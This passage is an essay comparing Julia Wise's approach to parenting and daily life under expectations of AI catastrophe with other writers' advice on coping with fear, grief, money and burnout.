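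Wise's essay reached readers well outside the movement. Wallace (2025) opened a *New York* magazine article, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, with it and credited her with articulating "a new kind of parenting anxiety". By October 2025, Wise's views on timing had changed a little, but her views on what to do had hardly changed. In 2024 she had expected the path from school to career to change at some point in her children's lifetimes. In the June 2025 essay she thought it very likely that AI would considerably change work, economics and daily life by the time they were adults, but they were still in normal school.

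### Chatbots and talk of extinction

Some parents Wise knows encourage their children to play with generative AI so that they grow up "AI-native". In 2024 she guessed that the benefit wasn't worth the risk of a child getting into "some weird headspace" or falling in love with the AI. She quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who expects that AIs will be able to be cool and intimidating, and that sufficiently superintelligent ones will know a person better than any friend, parent or therapist. Wise thinks it may be impossible in a few years to keep her children away from this "coolest of cool kids", but she isn't trying to make that happen sooner.

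Later reporting gives her caution some support. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) mentions research in which young children were more likely to treat AI as human and to trust chatbots. It also reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, intends to wait as long as possible before exposing his child to AI. His reluctance isn't evidence of harm, although he knows the products well.

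A reader of Wise's essay, however, described an eight-year-old who loves using ChatGPT as a tutor when he gets stuck on maths or English. Tutoring isn't quite the use Wise fears, and a parent could allow help with fractions but refuse an artificial friend, though a young child may not keep the two uses separate.

Wise says she and Kaufman tell their children "not a lot" about all this. One child became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, and a bit more about biological risks, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the Covid pandemic. Wise thinks they worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat because they hear more about those topics outside the family.

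Wise hasn't kept the subject from her children. She asked the older ones whether they were glad to be alive even if humanity ends soon. Craig C, a reader of her blog, learned at nine or ten that the sun would one day swallow the Earth, and the thought has stuck with him for decades even though that event is billions of years away. A child who hears that the danger may come before they grow up could take it much harder, and can do even less about it than their parents.

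### Parents outside the movement

By autumn 2026, children and their parents were much more likely to hear about AI risk from other people. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios says his post drew over 110 million views. Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk while publicly backing Coxon.

In *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), a CNN report republished by the Californian station KEYT, Brittany Shammas describes how such warnings reached Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington. Kinder was scrolling through social media on her way home from taking her children to school when she read AI insiders' claims that the technology could cause human extinction. She stopped, a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother,"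 she said. She said her number one task since becoming a mother had been to nurture her children and keep them alive.

Kinder had left a research job at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to start an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs, so she already knew how much the technology could disrupt society. She isn't a typical parent, and her story can't show how common the fear is. But it resembles Wise's experience in 2017, when an idea Wise had known about for six years began to feel like a threat to everything she cared about.

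## How her views compare with other writers on coping with AI doom

Other people in and around EA have written about how to live while expecting AI to go badly, and Wise has pointed readers to some of their work. At the end of *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she links to Zvi's advice for the worried and to a discussion by Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka of whether people who worry about human extinction should have children. On the EA Forum, she recommended an April 2023 compilation of pieces on mental health and the alignment problem. Michelle Hutchinson also credits Wise's comments on a draft with improving her essay about her feelings on the end of the world. Wise doesn't necessarily agree with every argument in the pieces she links to, so a closer comparison has to rely on her own essays.

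### How much daily life should change

Zvi thinks a good ordinary life is worth living even for someone who considers doom soon very likely. His first reason is that a normal future could still happen, because AI might stall or regulation might keep it out of most of the economy. Being unprepared for that future also does harm long before it arrives, because a person worries about it, finds it harder to relate to other people, and struggles to admit a mistake that has done so much damage. Living as if there were no tomorrow also stops being fun after a day, a week or perhaps a month, and even the shortest timelines he had seen were long enough for people to face the consequences.

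He would still move the most important items on a bucket list forward and give fun a bit more weight, which is close to Wise's "more grasshopper, less ant". He wrote this in 2023 and later said that he no longer fully endorsed every part of the post and that it should probably be updated for 2025, but that its core messages still seemed true.

Wise and Zvi seem further apart on money. Zvi tells worried people to keep saving for retirement much as they otherwise would, partly because savings let them influence events later, but he makes an exception for people who can improve the outcome by spending now. Wise and Kaufman are trying to do that by giving away some of their savings, though they have kept their retirement savings.

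In *When the world feels unstable*, Catherine Low uses a story about the physicist Richard Feynman to argue for carrying on. Shortly after working on the atomic bomb, Feynman saw people building a bridge and thought they were crazy to make something so useless. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead. The story is a biased example, since nobody would have been telling it after a nuclear war. It shows that a well-informed person can be wrong about the end being near, but not how often such people are wrong.

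Low's practical advice doesn't depend on the story. She tells readers to ask whether this is their moment to sprint and, if it isn't, to save some energy for later. She adds that people under pressure decide faster and consult fewer others, just when they most need to think carefully. She ends by offering the help of Wise's community health team.

Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, is more exact about when people should give up normal life. She says it depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do. Skipping sleep may help someone with five hours to solve a problem, but someone with a year will do better to sleep tonight. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage might sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours. People without such a clear plan should hold on to their general abilities,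 because wide reading, friendships and new skills are more likely to prove useful than whatever they would gain by giving them up.

Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the risk from AI peaked within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. Her advice against burning out rests less on timing than on her view that people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. This fills a gap in Wise's advice, because Salamon's argument, unlike the usual one for pacing yourself, doesn't get weaker as timelines shorten. It applies less to people who have a deadline and a fairly good understanding of what to do, such as someone drafting an AI bill before a vote.

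Salamon also separates changes that borrow from the future, like living on stimulants, from changes that build lasting capacity. Thinking about AI risk can prompt a person to make friends now instead of later, or to try research that might teach them something new. By this test Wise's changes at home are mild, because missing a week of school borrows very little from the future.

Ruiz argued for urgency in reply to *a defence of slowness at the end of the world*, an essay whose author wants to let the weeks pass uncounted and intends to carry on as normal, "because normal is more than enough for me". Wise isn't quite that relaxed. She lets the forecast change how her family spends its time, but only as much as an ordinary life allows.

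### What to do with fear and grief

Hutchinson can hardly bear the thought that her son might not reach adulthood, and reading *AI 2027* left her in tears. In her essay, one friend compares the feeling to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he mostly looks ahead but is sometimes overcome by vertigo when he looks down. Another stays calm by thinking "we will win". Hutchinson wants a concrete picture of what might happen but is wary of dwelling on how it feels because she fears she would break. In her view, people have a duty to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness, and they can understand the danger without dwelling on it, much as someone can measure the sun's brightness with instruments instead of going blind staring at it.

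In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) faces the prospect of doom directly. He puts humanity's chances at perhaps 3 or 5 per cent, and compares his situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that he and everyone else have the illness too. He allows himself to change a painful feeling only by making his beliefs truer or by changing the world. He rules out comforting falsehoods, as well as distractions that make him worse at dealing with the problem. He tries to make room for whatever grief is left, an approach he takes partly from acceptance and commitment therapy. He accepts the feeling but not the situation, and pursues whatever good is still available, just as someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would have no reason to burn the last thousand.

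Hutchinson and Ruby agree more than their imagery suggests. Both want accurate beliefs, and Ruby concedes that nobody should dwell on doom all the time. They disagree about whether it helps to feel the full weight of it. Neither offers evidence beyond personal experience, and Ruby's approach carries a real risk. One commenter thought it sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with all the energy going into rethinking doom in the hope that some missing insight would change the feeling.

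Wise seems closer to Hutchinson. She finds the worst futures very difficult to think about, and she and Kaufman don't tell their children much. Zvi's policy is similar. He wouldn't hide the danger from his children, but he sees no use in stressing that they may not grow up. In a comment under his post, Wise guessed that young children mainly mind their own death and being separated from people they love, so they might find some comfort in everyone dying together. She also described Kaufman's failed attempt to reassure their eight-year-old, who had asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. He said definitely not, because if you're alive, humans aren't extinct yet.

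That comfort probably works less well for adults. Hutchinson finds the thought of losing her husband slightly easier if she would die alongside him, but the same idea doesn't comfort her when she thinks of her son. For Ruby it makes things worse, because he can't take satisfaction in knowing that what he loves will continue.

Wise and Ruby also differ on how low mood affects judgement. Ruby thinks depression makes every prediction gloomier and tries to correct for it, whereas Wise's low moods made extinction seem less terrible. His correction would not have helped her in 2011, when she needed to notice that she was worrying too little.

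Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), has little interest in exploring such feelings. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and expects AI to kill everyone, gives three methods:

- He refuses to play the stock character who goes mad as the world ends.
- He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him.
- He decides to stay sane.

The third is the strangest. Yudkowsky believes his mind holds a kind of script for what he is about to do, and he declines to write a breakdown into it. He can get out of bed similarly, by picturing himself getting up and letting the picture turn into movement. He insists that he is editing a plan, not talking himself into a false prediction. He calls going crazy over the end of the world a "skill issue", meaning that a person may be able to overcome it by learning, not that they should be ashamed. He excludes problems with brain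 chemistry, for which he would sooner recommend medication.

Kaj Sotala objected in the comments that melodrama isn't the main problem. He argued that the end of the world is so unlike anything people have dealt with that they may not know what a sane response would be. Wise helps more with this than Yudkowsky does, because she describes an ordinary week in some detail, including who gets pancakes and when. Her account is less useful to someone who knows what to do but is too frightened to do it.

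### Whether calm depends on the odds

For *Asterisk* magazine, Ozy interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, is on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the community working on existential risk. Gray has multiple sclerosis, and he had stopped worrying about old age because he expected the disease to kill him first. Now he doesn't worry much about the disease getting worse, because he expects AI to kill him before that happens.

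Ozy objected that an actuarial table showed a life expectancy of another 47 years, and that getting only five would be a nasty surprise. The interviewees thought this naive, since a car accident, cancer or a nuclear war could have cut those years short anyway. They agreed that certain death in five years is worse than a 50 per cent chance of not living the full 47. But they claimed that AI risk is a much worse version of a problem everyone already has to cope with.

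This improves on the C. S. Lewis passage that Wise quotes, because it takes the odds into account. But Gray had practice at facing mortality, and some people have to face it for the first time along with AI risk. A commenter under Ruby's guide had felt more or less immortal until the age of 35, when illness and news about AI arrived together, and then had panic attacks for months.

Thinking about the odds can also be comforting. A friend told Hutchinson that AI will extend her son's life on average, because it could extend it so much if things go well, and she finds this surprisingly reassuring. With invented numbers, for example, if a child has a 30 per cent chance of dying very soon, a 60 per cent chance of living another 80 years and a 10 per cent chance of living another 1,000, the average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 148 years. But that child still has a 30 per cent chance of dying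 very soon, and a parent may care more about that than about the average.

Wise's advice doesn't depend on a particular probability of doom. Her argument that a short life can be worth having applies whatever the chance of an early death, and most of what she does with her children makes sense across a wide range of forecasts. Her own alarm was more sensitive to forecasts, and took hold in 2017 when a friend became worried that timelines were short. Ruby's advice depends more on his estimate of the odds, and one of his readers thought a much lower estimate would change the guide substantially.

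*Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in June 2025, questions the feeling of doom itself. It accepts that AI is a real concern but suggests that the desperate tone comes from somewhere else, perhaps from pain so early in life that the person had no words for it. On this account, people project the pain onto the world and confirm one another's horror. This feels a little like being heard but never comforts them, so they have to sound the alarm louder. The post also argues that fear is the wrong tool for a slow problem. Frightening people makes sense in a burning house, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it only leaves them exhausted as well as trapped.

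The proposal is that the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 feels basically like June 2025. A commenter replied that most people with short timelines were expecting something like 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. That was a good answer in 2025, but it is weaker now because in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Without one, a quiet January 2028 would count against that forecast.

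The theory about early pain is hard to test, as its author admits, and a frightened person can still be right about the danger. Wise shares some of the author's doubts. She knows that many groups have wrongly expected the end of the world, and that her mood affects what she believes. But she doesn't conclude that AI is less dangerous, and people can follow her advice about hugs and holidays without waiting until 2028.

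### Does calm show disbelief?

A reader of Ozy's article wondered whether the interviewees really believed what they said about timelines. The changes they had made to their lives looked mundane, and the reader would expect people to do something wilder if the world were ending. The reader thought social pressure might be leading them to say, even to themselves, that they thought the end was near. The reader also suggested other explanations. People may not feel allowed to behave strangely when nobody else does, wild choices can go badly if the forecast is wrong, and holidays and childcare may be the best options people have.

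Zvi answers a similar challenge about why people who expect doom don't run up huge debts. It is fair to check whether someone who says the world is definitely ending soon acts like it, but someone who says it might end, at an unknown date, still has good reason to do many normal things. If they borrow money due in 2033, they have to be ready to repay it in case the world hasn't ended by then, so they haven't gained much. As he points out, a person needs far less certainty to devote their career to the problem than to gamble their finances on doom.

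Wise's kittens and family trips don't show whether she believes what she says, because she chose changes that would also suit a normal future. Her giving is better evidence, since few couples would give away 81 per cent of a year's income for a belief they didn't hold.

Her history gives the objection some force, though. From 2011 to 2017 she accepted that AI might end everything, but it hardly affected what she did. Anyone who took her calm in those years as a sign that the belief hadn't sunk in would have been right. Zvi thinks many people similarly wall the information off from the rest of their minds. Such a person can look just like someone who has faced the danger and made peace with it, so what people give up for the belief is a better guide to whether it has sunk in than how calm they seem.

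### Long projects

The reader of Ozy's post who takes comfort in being remembered couldn't sympathise with the interviewees at all. They have specific problems to solve and a backlog of work to write up, and an AI that devours everything humans have made would make it all seem "a bit pointless".

Much of what Wise values escapes this objection, since the value of a good breakfast with her children doesn't depend on future generations. Having several goals, as she recommends, also means that losing one isn't losing everything. But she has long-term projects too, including her work for EA and her children's education. A project that matters only if humanity survives keeps 80 per cent of its expected value if the chance of survival is 80 per cent. At Ruby's 5 per cent, it keeps very little, and the objection becomes serious.

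Ozy's reader concluded that they would stop looking for paid work and finish what they cared about if they knew only a few years were left, but that they still have to find a job because they don't know this. That settles what to do, but it doesn't restore the comfort of expecting the work to last, and Wise has no replacement for that comfort.

### Who the advice is for

Yudkowsky expects that almost nobody can copy his methods and tells readers to find their own. He may be slightly too pessimistic, since Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the piece, said various forms of the advice had helped him be less melodramatic.

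Zvi is more willing to generalise. He thinks it still makes sense to have children, and can think of only a very small number of people whose work on AI might change that, telling the reader that "yours is not one of them". Wise is more permissive, because she treats putting the work first as a valid choice. Salamon made a similar choice around 2016. She badly wanted a child but decided that short timelines, and what she might contribute to AI safety, probably ruled it out. The people she consulted mostly thought her reasoning was sound, but she ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression", finding it hard to care about anything. This is one person's story, but it suggests that giving up a family for the work may also reduce someone's capacity to do it.

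A reader told Salamon that many people need to hear nearly the opposite of her advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things and still cope. Wise later had a similar worry about her own 2019 essay on having several goals. Low addresses the problem by giving different readers different advice. She begs those who could make a difference if very capable AI arrives within a few years to keep going, and tells everyone else not to abandon valuable work just because they can't act on the most urgent scenarios.

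Wise hasn't drawn such a line. She advises student organisers to present both the normal path and dropping out for AI safety as views that members hold. She compares this to EA dinners where she serves vegan meals. Guests often assume she is vegan, and she doesn't want them to think the movement requires it. A newcomer could misread a calm or frantic colleague in the same way.

Low's division gives people more guidance, but to use it they have to judge their own importance, which they may do badly. Salamon describes EAs burning out on more or less random machine-learning internships because they felt that AI risk demanded it. Someone who isn't sure which of Low's groups they belong to could use Salamon's question about maps and try to say exactly what the extra hours would achieve.
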